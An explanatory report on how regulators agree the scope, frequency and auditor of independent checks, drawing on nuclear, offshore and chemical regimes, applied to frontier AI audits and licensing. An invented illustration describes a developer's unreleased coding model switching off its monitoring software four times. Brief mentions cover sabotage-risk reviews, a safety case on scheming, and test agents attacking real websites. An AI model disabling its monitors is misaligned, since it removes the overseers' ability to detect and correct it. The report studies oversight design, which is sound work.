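# Third-party audits of AI developers: how scope, frequency and auditor are agreed with a regulator

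## What is a third-party audit of an AI developer?

A third-party audit of an AI developer is an examination in which an outside body uses non-public information to check the company's claims and practices against a standard. The companies concerned are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the most capable level available. Laws identify them by the computing power they use and the revenue they earn. The audits that researchers and lawmakers have in mind deal with safety and security, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether a thief could copy it, and whether the company would notice, and anyone would act, if it behaved in a way nobody intended.

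Other industries routinely use outside checks. Accountants examine company accounts and laboratories test electrical goods, and people rely on their conclusions without seeing the ledgers or the tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains.

Before an audit starts, somebody has to settle the audit terms: its scope (what the auditor examines, over what period and against which standard), its frequency, and who the auditor will be. Who sets these terms, and whether a regulator has to agree to them, can matter as much as whether an audit takes place.

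### Audit, evaluation and verification

The term "audit" is used loosely. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as people who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them, which conflates evaluation with auditing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for any assessment, evaluation, audit or verification by outsiders.

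Brundage and colleagues distinguish more precisely between evaluation, verification and audit. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses a property of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Verification checks whether one specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a company says it used in training. An audit is a broader, systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and uses that evidence to give assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

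When specialists ask a model a set of laboratory questions to see how much it could help with a dangerous pathogen, they are conducting an evaluation. Checking that the developer ran those questions on the same version of the model that it later released is verification. An auditor might do both, or have others do them, and would also read the minutes of the meeting where managers approved the release, interview the staff who ran the test, and compare all of it with what the company had promised.

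In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood, thinks even this vocabulary blurs the difference between producing facts (running the pathogen test) and analysing evidence (judging what the test and everything else add up to). Buck says much of the literature, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, conflates the two. They require different skills, and Buck expects developers themselves to report most of the relevant facts during the riskiest period, with outsiders producing only a small part. If that is right, an auditor will often work several steps away from the measurements, and the audit's reliability will be limited by how well the auditor can check them. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has done both kinds of work. Its capability tests produce facts, while its review of a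 report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models analysed evidence that Anthropic had assembled. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits in the field, at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion can carry.

Much of the work outsiders do for AI developers is not auditing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes three roles for outsiders. Some confirm the developer's own results by re-running tests or checking the reasoning. Others test the same safety claim with their own methods. A third group provides expertise or extra staff for a test the company wants to run, without checking anyone's claims.

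### Internal audit and inspection

Large companies also audit themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a function inside the company that reports directly to the board and gives it independent assurance about governance, risk management and controls. The discipline dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies and banks. Internal auditors should in principle have unrestricted access to company information, which is more than most outsiders get, and they can follow a problem for months.

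A third-party audit exists so that people outside the company can rely on its conclusion. An internal auditor answers to the board, and a customer, insurer or regulator may never learn what the auditor found. An audit is still internal if the company outsources all of it to another firm. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 keeps both kinds of audit. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that this is because management should not be the only judge of whether its controls work.

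Inspection by a regulator differs again because the inspector can legally require a company to hand over documents, and the regulator can follow a bad finding with an order or a penalty. Government testing of AI models has mostly lacked such powers. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed, but Brundage and colleagues record that companies took part voluntarily.

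Brundage and colleagues argue against leaving audits entirely to government inspectors because the technology changes quickly, auditing it takes rare skills and sustained access to company secrets, and most governments struggle to recruit and keep people who can do it. They also make a political argument, that private auditors keep the power to oversee AI from collecting in one institution. But they acknowledge the case against private checking, citing the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about regulators who defer too far to a company's certification of its own work. They propose that private bodies carry out audits while governments set minimum requirements for auditors, supervise them and punish negligent ones. This division of labour is reasonable, though it leaves open how far public supervision should reach into the terms of a single audit.

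### The four parties

The developer knows the most about its model because its staff built it, ran the tests and saw the incidents. It has good reasons to want an audit, which can catch a fault before it causes an expensive accident, reassure large customers and help in court. But it also wants to protect its secrets and release on time. Brundage and colleagues describe how internal safety teams under deadline pressure may narrow their questions or sign off early. Left to itself, the developer sets the terms of the audit. In the Frontier Model Forum's account, developers call in assessors at the times and depths they judge most likely to yield useful results.

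An auditor knows what the developer shows it and what it has learned at other companies, so it can make comparisons that no developer can make alone. It wants a reputation for rigour, but it also wants to be paid and invited back. These aims can conflict because auditors contract with the companies they examine.

The regulator wants to protect the public and needs grounds for acting. It has legal power but usually much less technical knowledge than the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, bases its approach to American state policy on this imbalance. In that approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they hold much of the expertise, and government bodies verify their claims.

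The standard-setter, a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), writes criteria that two competent auditors should apply in the same way. It knows general practice but usually nothing about recent incidents at a particular company. In frontier AI, this role is only partly filled. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. Developers' own published safety policies fill part of the gap, but this works badly when the policy is vague. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a typical commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could show a company had broken.

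### Why the terms decide what an audit is worth

Larkfield, an invented developer, promises in its published safety policy to test every model for dangerous abilities before release, publish the results, and investigate safety incidents promptly. It picks an audit firm, Mercer, to check its published documents every January. Mercer reviews the past year's releases, finds a complete test report for each one, and certifies that the published documents fully comply with the policy.

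In March, an unreleased model that Larkfield's engineers use to write code switches off the software that monitors it four times in three weeks. The incident log records each case, but nobody investigates. In April a different auditor, Oduya, is given access to unreleased models and incident logs. Its staff read the entries, reproduce the behaviour, and report a serious failure of control.

Both reports are accurate. Mercer correctly answered a narrow question about documents. But a weakness in any one of the audit's terms (scope, frequency or choice of auditor) is enough to hide the failure. If Larkfield had given Mercer the incident logs in January, Mercer would still have found nothing, because the events happened two months later. If Mercer had returned in April but reviewed only published documents, it would again have found full compliance. Even with the logs in April, it would have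 needed someone on staff who could tell a disabled monitor from a routine fault and was willing to report it at the risk of losing the client.

A reader who sees only the headline "independent auditor finds full compliance" cannot know any of this. Financial auditors have faced a version of this problem for decades and call it the expectations gap. The public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, but the auditor agreed to do much less. A narrow audit can still be useful if readers know how narrow it was. The problem in Larkfield's case is that the company chose the audit's narrow scope itself, and it had the most to lose from a wide one.

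### Licences, safety cases and confidential information

A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The regulator that grants it can attach binding conditions, and can punish the holder or withdraw the licence if the holder breaks them. This gives the regulator leverage before the dangerous activity begins, and an audit can supply part of the evidence for granting or keeping the licence. Approval regimes of this sort have often followed disasters. Brundage and colleagues recall that American drug makers did not need approval before sale until a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. In aviation, by contrast, industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced some mandatory certification, because they believed that aviation could not reach its full commercial potential unless the federal government acted to raise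 safety standards. A government can also license auditors, separately from the companies they audit.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a reviewer looks for a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions and conditions on which it depends. For example, the claim might be that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone develop biological weapons, and the evidence might be that it did badly on questions about laboratory technique. The claim follows only if those questions covered the steps that actually stop amateurs, the testers drew out the model's full ability, and the company keeps running the same version with the same safeguards. A reviewer may accept every test result and still reject the case because one of these conditions fails. Outside reviewers have already examined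 a Google DeepMind safety case in this way. It argued that a model was incapable of scheming, which means covertly working against its developers.

Publication alone cannot tell outsiders everything they need to know about an AI developer, because some of what an auditor needs should stay secret. A detailed account of how a model might help someone make a weapon could itself help them, and a full description of a safeguard makes the safeguard easier to defeat. Companies also have commercial secrets. Some dangerous systems are used only inside the company, so testing its public products will not reveal how they behave. Published results also rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether somebody softened an awkward finding. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish only a conclusion. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. Readers who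 cannot see the evidence have to trust the auditor instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the auditor deserves that trust. Publication is still worth having, since anyone can check a published fact.

### From self-reporting to a legal duty

Until 2026, frontier developers in the United States largely decided what outsiders could examine. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in December 2025 had only the access of an ordinary user. The few with more access worked under confidential contracts that they negotiated individually, and developers could influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and whether it was published. The first state laws on frontier AI, beginning with California's in 2025, required companies to disclose more about their risk management but did not require them to hire an auditor.

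In February 2025 a member of the Illinois House introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, which proposed a yearly outside audit. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement and then, according to the NYU Stern Center, dropped it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. On July 6, 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a different bill, making the state the first to require such audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move away from relying only on documents that developers write about themselves.

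Technology trade groups had opposed the bill as premature, correctly noting that the field had no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center replied that the audit duty would not start until 2028, and that a legal deadline was the most likely way to produce auditors and methods. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill.

Events in 2026 then strengthened the case for audits. AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites, and the heads of leading AI companies afterwards committed to independent evaluation. In September OpenAI went beyond voluntary commitments and supported making audits a requirement, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. California created rules for auditors the same month, though Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation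 Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that developers there still don't need an audit to do business.

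## How do regulators of hazardous sites agree independent checks?

Larkfield, the invented developer, could buy a narrow audit because nobody outside the company had the power to object. Companies that run nuclear sites, offshore platforms and chemical plants face similar temptations, but their regulators have legal powers over at least some of the audit terms.

Usually a general rule sets some of the terms of an independent check, the company drafts the rest, and the regulator can approve, change or reject particular parts. Regimes differ in which parts these are, and in whether the regulator must act before the check starts or can only object afterwards.

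### British nuclear site licences

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to operate a nuclear reactor in Britain without a site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants the licence and attaches whatever conditions it considers "necessary or desirable in the interests of safety". This gives ONR broad discretion, according to *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a commentary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, but in practice it attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every licence. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) lists them all, from fences and staff training to radioactive waste and decommissioning.

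The conditions can be this short because most of them prescribe very little. Typically the licensee (the company that holds the licence) must "make and implement adequate arrangements" for something. Condition 10, for example, requires such arrangements for training everyone on site whose work may affect safety, but it lists no courses or pass marks. The licensee has to work out what training is adequate, write it down and provide it. It breaks the condition if its arrangements are inadequate or if it fails to follow them.

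Two more paragraphs appear in many of the licence conditions. One requires the licensee, which drafts all the arrangements, to submit for approval any parts that ONR specifies. The other bars the licensee from changing an approved part unless ONR approves the change. If ONR never asks to approve the training arrangements, for example, the licensee can revise them freely as long as they stay adequate. This lets a regulator with limited staff concentrate on the arrangements that worry it most, but it also means that the licence alone doesn't show how tightly ONR controls a given site.

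The handbook colour-codes six regulatory powers in the text of the conditions. The conditions do not define these powers, but use them consistently enough to show what each one does.

| Power | What ONR does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Allows a step that the licensee may not take without it | After a shutdown that ONR has ordered, the licensee may not restart the plant until ONR consents (condition 31) |
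| Approval | Fixes a document or arrangement, which the licensee may then change only with a new approval | ONR approves operating rules, the limits within which a plant must run (condition 23) |
| Direction | Orders the licensee to do something or to stop | ONR directs the licensee to shut down a plant, operation or process (condition 31) |
| Agreement | Relaxes a requirement that already binds the licensee | ONR agrees to a longer interval between maintenance checks (condition 28) |
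| Specification | Picks out what a duty applies to | ONR specifies extra tests and inspections, after consulting the licensee (condition 29) |
| Notification | Gives the licensee a notice that has legal effect | ONR notifies the licensee that someone authorised to control operations is unfit, and that person may not continue (condition 12) |

If ONR does nothing, a licensee cannot take a step that needs ONR's consent, but it can carry on where ONR has the power to specify arrangements for approval and has not used it. Condition 1 also lets ONR modify or withdraw an approval, direction or consent at any time, and requires every such communication to be in writing.

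The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) relies on permissions most heavily while a site is under construction. *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), its guide for applicants, explains that a company can receive a licence well before construction starts and before it has finished the safety report that justifies building. ONR then sets hold points, which are stages that the licensee may not pass without permission. Typical hold points are the first structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety, the arrival of nuclear fuel, and the first time the reactor sustains a chain reaction. At each one, the licensee submits a safety case for the next step and ONR assesses it. The timing of these checks therefore depends on the project's progress rather than on fixed dates.

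### The safety committee and the periodic review

Of the standard conditions, Condition 13 comes closest to requiring an independent check by someone other than ONR. The licensee must set up a nuclear safety committee and refer certain matters to it for advice. Other conditions specify some of these matters. ONR can add to the list any arrangements or documents that the licence requires, and any matter on the site that affects safety. It can therefore make a licensee refer a safety matter that the licensee would rather keep from the committee, provided ONR knows about it.

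ONR must approve the committee's terms of reference before the licensee can form the committee, so the scope of its work is settled before its first meeting. ONR must also approve any later change to the terms.

ONR does not approve committee members in advance, but it can reject them after they are appointed. The licensee must appoint at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of its operation, and five members, including an independent one, must be present for a meeting. Immediately after each appointment, the licensee must give ONR the person's name, qualifications, current posts and relevant experience. If ONR then notifies the licensee that it does not agree to the appointment, that person must leave the committee. The members as a group must be able to consider anything likely to come before them and to advise with authority and, as far as is reasonably practicable,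 independently. Assessing competence across the group seems right, because one person is unlikely to know both reactor physics and how tired operators make mistakes.

A veto after an appointment may be almost as strong in practice as approval before it, because a licensee has little reason to appoint someone it expects ONR to object to. A veto also lets ONR avoid holding up every routine change of membership.

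The committee only advises, but if the licensee intends to reject its advice, even in part, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and explain why. The licensee must send ONR a full and accurate record of each meeting, including any advice given, within 14 days, and ONR can also ask for the papers. For urgent proposals, the licensee may seek advice outside a meeting, but only under arrangements that the committee has considered and ONR has approved.

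The committee is limited as an independent check. Six of its seven members can work for the licensee, and at the smallest valid meeting four insiders could outvote one outsider. Condition 13 has no rule on who pays the independent member or what other business they may do with the company. The committee resembles an internal audit function with an outsider added and a direct line to the regulator. ONR's inspectors and assessors provide most of the outside scrutiny.

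Condition 15 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for periodic and systematic review of its safety cases, but sets no interval. As elsewhere, the licensee proposes the arrangements and ONR can require it to submit parts of them for approval. ONR can also direct the licensee in writing to carry out a review and report on it. The direction can set the scope, intervals and deadline without amending the licence. ONR cannot use this condition to choose the reviewer, because the licensee reviews its own safety case and reports the result.

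### The complaint that British nuclear regulation is disproportionate

The regime relies heavily on the regulator's judgment. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce published a review that strongly criticised the British nuclear sector as too cautious about risk. According to a summary by 39 Essex Chambers, the review also found that safety cases were becoming longer, more technical and more complex, which burdened existing and prospective licensees. In March 2026 the Government committed to carrying out all 47 recommendations as quickly as possible.

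The review recommended simpler safety cases that licensees can use, partly because a document too long for plant staff to follow does little to keep the plant safe. It also recommended a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, a single body to take decisions now spread among several regulators. One of the existing regulators would take the lead until Parliament passes the legislation. It is still unclear how much of ONR's licensing work the Commission would take over.

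The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has mostly accepted the Taskforce's criticism. Mike Finnerty, its chief executive and chief nuclear inspector, wrote in the foreword to ONR's 2026 guide that the Taskforce had identified areas where ONR could be ambitious and become more efficient. But he mildly disagreed with the diagnosis, describing the existing licensing process as proportionate, flexible and adaptive. ONR has since begun to revise its guidance and has consulted on new safety assessment principles, with a final version expected in December 2026. It is also working with the Government on a plan to "reset" the approach to risk.

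The barristers judged in August 2026 that nothing ONR had done amounted to a radical reset, though the larger changes were still to come. They also set out the case for caution. A safety case has to remain detailed enough to satisfy ONR that the licensee is managing nuclear risks, and a failure could be catastrophic. Both sides have a point, and they disagree less about the powers in the licence than about how much evidence ONR should demand and how much risk it should accept. ONR could demand less evidence and accept more risk while keeping all 36 licence conditions, so the public could not tell from an approval alone that the standard behind it had changed.

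### Offshore platforms in the United States

American offshore operators have to hire an outside auditor. The duty grew out of the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010. That October, the regulator at the time issued the first rule requiring operators to have a safety and environmental management system (SEMS), according to *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations based on analysis* by the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over in 2011. The first rule let operators use either a qualified third party or their own qualified employees as auditors, according to the National Academies' *Role of BSEE in Evaluating SEMS Programs*. BSEE changed the rule in April 2013 to require audits by accredited outside firms.

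A SEMS is the operator's documented system for managing hazards. It includes hazard analysis, training, equipment maintenance, incident investigation and the authority of any worker to stop a dangerous job. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* requires the audit to include every element of the system, so an operator could not leave out incident records as Larkfield did.

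The operator's main choice about scope is which facilities the auditors visit. It must send BSEE a written audit plan at least 30 days before the audit, and BSEE can change the list of facilities. The audit can go ahead without approval, so the operator's list stands if BSEE does not respond. BSEE's power to change the list is small but useful, because an operator with twenty platforms could most easily make itself look good by sending the auditors to the best three.

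The rule requires the first audit within two years of the system's introduction and later ones every three years. The three years run from the start of one audit to the start of the next, so a slow audit does not postpone the one after it. Exploratory drilling in the Arctic must be audited in every year of drilling, with a visit to every facility while drilling is under way.

BSEE can also direct an operator to have an additional audit, at the operator's expense, because of findings from BSEE's own inspections and evaluations or an event such as an accident. Alternatively, BSEE can carry out the audit itself. An operator therefore knows the latest date of its next audit, but the audit could come sooner.

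BSEE controls the choice of auditor indirectly. It approves accreditation bodies, which must meet an international standard and which it may audit. These bodies assess and accredit audit firms. The operator then picks any accredited firm and includes the firm's qualifications in its audit plan. BSEE therefore does not vet the auditor for each audit, which would be a lot of work when many operators need audits. The weakness is that an operator can choose the accredited firm it finds easiest to deal with.

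The leader of the audit team must come from the audit firm and have no affiliation with the operator. The regulation requires no other outsiders, so the rest of the team can be the operator's staff. Insiders know the equipment, which saves time on a crowded platform, but they are also checking their colleagues' work. The regulation also sets no waiting period before an auditor can take a job with the operator, although the industry standards it incorporates add their own requirements for auditors.

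Those standards come from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, and the Center for Offshore Safety, an industry body. Where they conflict with the regulation, the regulation prevails. The industry thus supplies many of the audit criteria, and the government decides which version of the standards is binding.

Within 60 days of the end of the audit, the operator must send BSEE the audit report and a plan for correcting each deficiency, with the name and job title of the person responsible. Having both documents lets BSEE judge whether the schedule is acceptable and the plan deals with the findings. It tells the operator if either falls short, and it may check afterwards that the repairs took place. Its sanctions range from a formal notice and civil penalties to disqualifying the company as an operator. In the Arctic it can also order a shutdown if the correction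 plan is unsatisfactory.

### Chemical plants in the United States

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a Risk Management Program for facilities that hold more than set amounts of certain toxic or flammable substances. According to the text reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Compliance audits* (2024), owners must certify at least every three years that they have evaluated their own compliance. This audit needs only one person who knows the process, and that person can be an employee.

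Under EPA's amendments of March 2024, a third-party audit is required in only two circumstances. One is an accidental release serious enough that the owner must report it. The other is a decision by the implementing agency, which is either EPA or a state that runs the programme on its behalf. The agency can require an audit because conditions at the plant could lead to a release, or because an earlier third-party auditor was not competent or independent enough. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, describes the audit after an accident as a follow-up to the company's own analysis of what went wrong. The agency can set a different deadline for that audit.

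The Code of Federal Regulations' *Third-party audits* sets the audit's scope, which is whether the plant's accident-prevention procedures are adequate and whether staff follow them. The owner determines and documents that the auditor qualifies. EPA does not accredit auditors or approve the owner's choice, and the owner does not have to send EPA an audit plan.

To qualify, an auditor must know the regulation, have experience with that type of plant, and be trained or certified in auditing. The auditor must act impartially and gain nothing from the outcome beyond the fee. Every outsider on the team signs a conflict-of-interest statement and cannot work for the owner for at least two years after the final report, except to carry out further audits. As on the platforms, an outsider leads the team, but plant staff can join it.

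The two-year bar deals with auditors who might go easy on a future employer, but it does little about those who hope to be hired for the next audit, which the rule expressly allows. Nor does it exclude people with past ties to the company, so a retired employee can qualify if a company pension or health plan is the only remaining financial link. Someone who spent thirty years running similar equipment may notice things an outsider would miss, but the owner decides whether that person's judgment is independent.

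The reporting rules are stricter. The final report must record the views of the full team and summarise any significant changes from the draft, which makes it harder for the company to have a finding softened without a record of the change. Within 90 days of receiving the report, the owner must prepare a response to every finding and a schedule for the repairs. A senior officer certifies this response under penalty of law, and the board's audit committee, if there is one, receives a copy. The owner keeps the two most recent reports at the plant, but the section does not require the owner to send them to EPA, so EPA may never see a bad report unless it asks. The agency separately audits the risk management plans that companies file with it, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Audits*, but in those audits an official reviews the plan, and no outside auditor examines the plant.

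It is doubtful that any of this will take effect. EPA first added third-party audits to the programme in its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017), a rule published a week before Donald Trump's first inauguration, with compliance dates in 2021 and 2022. In December 2019, before compliance was due, EPA rescinded the audit provisions among others. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, EPA said it no longer considered them "reasonable or practicable". The Biden administration restored them in 2024, with compliance due by May 10, 2027, and on February 24, 2026, EPA proposed to change them again.

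*EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (National Law Review, 2026) describes two alternatives in the 2026 proposal. EPA could rescind the third-party audit provisions but continue to use such audits in settlements with companies that have broken the rules. Or it could keep the provisions only for plants with two reportable accidents within five years, change the requirements on auditor independence and reporting to the board, and end the audit requirement after ten years. The changes were still a proposal in August 2026, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). EPA had earlier said it expected to publish a final rule late that year.

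EPA mainly argues that nobody has shown that the 2024 requirements would reduce accidents. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements As Key Questions* reports that EPA cites a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the new requirements existed. EPA also expects the whole package of changes, including those to audits, to save companies about $235 million to $242 million a year, according to its entry in the regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget.

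The fall in accidents shows that plants can become safer without compulsory third-party audits, but not what the audits would have added, because no compliance date for them has ever arrived. EPA is partly responsible for this lack of evidence, since it adopted the requirement twice, withdrew it once before it could produce any data, and may now withdraw it again. Companies have also had little reason to train or hire auditors for a duty that changes with each president. The proposed threshold of two accidents would make the audits rarer and would let a company audit its own plant after the first serious release.

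### Millstone

In 1996, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved both the outside checker and the checker's plan before the checks began at Millstone, a nuclear power station on the Connecticut coast. None of the three regimes above has the regulator approve both in advance.

By the spring of 1996, all three reactors at the Millstone nuclear plant were out of service. George Galatis, an engineer at the operating company, had complained that staff routinely moved an entire reactor core into the spent fuel pool during refuelling, which the plant's safety analysis did not support. Inspectors then found wider discrepancies between how the plant was built and run and the documents its licences were based on. Internal quality checks at Northeast Utilities, the parent company, should have caught such problems, so the company's promise that it had found and fixed everything carried little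 weight on its own.

On August 14, 1996, the NRC issued an order creating an Independent Corrective Action Verification Program. The order was confirmatory, meaning that the company had agreed to its terms. Before the company could restart a reactor, an outside team had to verify that the company had found and corrected the departures from the reactor's design and licence documents, and that it had procedures to stop them from recurring. The company hired and paid the team, but the NRC had to approve the team and its review plan, including its scope, before work started.

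The order also required the team to report its findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over a draft that the regulator had not seen. The team then commented on the company's proposed corrections. Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm, reviewed Units 1 and 3, and Parsons Power reviewed Unit 2.

The NRC issued a second order in October 1996 because employees who raised safety concerns at Millstone had suffered for it. Checking pipes and drawings would not have shown whether the company would listen to the next employee who raised concerns, as Galatis had. The order required the company to hire another independent third party to oversee how it dealt with such concerns, and the NRC again had to approve the choice and the oversight plan. The firm selected was Little Harbor Consultants.

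These checks had no fixed interval and lasted until the NRC was satisfied. The company had a strong financial reason to cooperate, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Unit 3 returned to service in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999. The owner retired Unit 1 without restarting it.

Millstone is the clearest example of a regulator agreeing all the important terms of a third-party check with a company, but it is an unusual case. The NRC was dealing with one site whose failures were public and whose reactors were already shut down, so it could examine one plan and a few contractors closely. We can't infer from Millstone whether a regulator could do the same every year for a whole industry, or how hard a company would resist an order that interrupted a profitable operation.

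### How the four regimes divide the decisions

To manage the number of cases, BSEE uses accreditation, and ONR can call in only the documents it wants. Both approaches save the regulator time but give it less control over individual cases. EPA's rule takes even less of the regulator's time, and it leaves the owner to judge whether its own auditor is independent. The chemical plant entries below describe the 2024 rule, which companies do not yet have to follow.

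| Regime | Scope | Frequency | Checker | Regulator's strongest power over the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear sites | ONR approves the safety committee's terms of reference and can add matters; it can direct what a periodic review covers | Licensee proposes; ONR can approve the arrangements or direct the intervals | Licensee appoints the committee, with at least one independent member, and reviews its own safety cases | Approval of the terms of reference, and a veto over members after their appointment |
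| US offshore platforms | Regulation requires every element of the management system; operator lists the facilities | Every three years after the first audit; yearly for Arctic exploratory drilling; extra audits on BSEE's direction | Operator picks an accredited firm | Changing the list of facilities, ordering extra audits and approving the bodies that accredit auditors |
| US chemical plants | Regulation requires a review of the accident-prevention provisions | After a reportable accident or when the agency requires it | Owner picks the auditor and documents that it qualifies | Requiring an audit because of conditions at the plant or a defective earlier audit |
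| Millstone, from 1996 | NRC order sets the aims; outside team writes a plan for NRC approval | Once for each reactor, before restart | Company hires a team that the NRC approves | Approval of both the team and the plan, with the reactor shut until the NRC is satisfied |

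## How has hazardous-site licensing been adapted to frontier AI?

An AI licence modelled on Britain's nuclear site licence would name a holder, define when a licence is required, require a safety case, and set points where work must stop until the regulator allows it to continue. It would also require periodic review and an outside audit, which the nuclear licence does not require. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed AI versions of most of these parts. The holder is the hardest part to adapt because an AI developer has no site.

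### Who or what would need a licence

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers licensing both the release of a model and its development. A developer would need a deployment licence before releasing a frontier model widely, and would keep it only while it met safety standards. It might also need a licence to train the model, because models can be stolen before release, companies use them internally and show them to paid testers well before the public sees them, and some may never be sold. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run.

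Governments require permission to develop a product less often than to sell one, but there are precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought licensing was warranted only for the riskiest AI, and warned that it could overburden developers of the systems that existed in 2023.

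ControlAI, a campaign group, would go further. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) into a regulator that issues three kinds of licence:

- A training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step. Applicants would submit plans for reducing risk, including how they would shut down a system that proved too dangerous.
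- A compute licence for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An application licence for anyone building a product on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the product does not make the model significantly more capable.

The compute licence would cover even relatively small data centres. One running at exactly 10^17 FLOP per second would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold by itself. Such broad coverage is defensible if a developer can split one training run across several data centres, but it would also require licences for many businesses that don't train models.

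ControlAI would also ban some capabilities in models of any size. One ban covers AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Unlike any nuclear licence condition on a power company, this ban would stop a central part of the leading developers' business, since they all plan to use their models for AI research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation should apply to the company and cover its risky activities as a whole. Some dangers have little to do with the properties of any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing both. Models can also be more dangerous in combination. For example, a highly capable model that doesn't know how to make biological weapons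 might work with a weaker one that does. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could be used to decide which companies need a licence, though they do not call for licensing and the approach would also suit lighter duties.

The scope of an audit depends partly on what the government licenses. Larkfield, the invented developer, never released the coding model that switched off its monitor four times in March, so a licence covering only deployment would have given the regulator no authority over that model. A development licence would have helped if it had required Larkfield to keep an incident register and act on it. A licence for the whole company could have covered the model, the monitor and the managers who ignored the log.

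### What triggers the duty

A nuclear operator knows that it has a reactor, but often nobody knows whether an AI model is dangerous until after it has been trained. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends using computing power as a proxy for danger because a company can estimate it in advance. A high threshold also exempts nearly all developers. Belfield expected only a few companies to cross 10^26 FLOP, each only once or twice a year.

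Ball and Ramakrishnan think the training-compute threshold is already failing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each question after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and was almost certainly trained with less than the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Training compute is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed runs, or the computing power used to generate training data, and companies could exploit those rules to stay just under the threshold.

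A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would avoid these problems but create a worse one, because a developer could escape regulation by not looking for those capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a spending threshold instead. Their sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending is easier to check than FLOP. But if training keeps getting cheaper, a company spending well below $1 billion could eventually build a system that only the largest companies can build now, so this threshold would need revision too.

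*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a compute threshold that moves over time. It could cover any model whose compute is within a factor of ten of the largest model's at the time, and regulators could add other tests, such as the number of users or particular dangerous capabilities. A moving threshold stops the law from gradually covering ordinary models. The additional tests matter because the threshold does little about small models that are unusually capable.

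### Safety cases and stopping points

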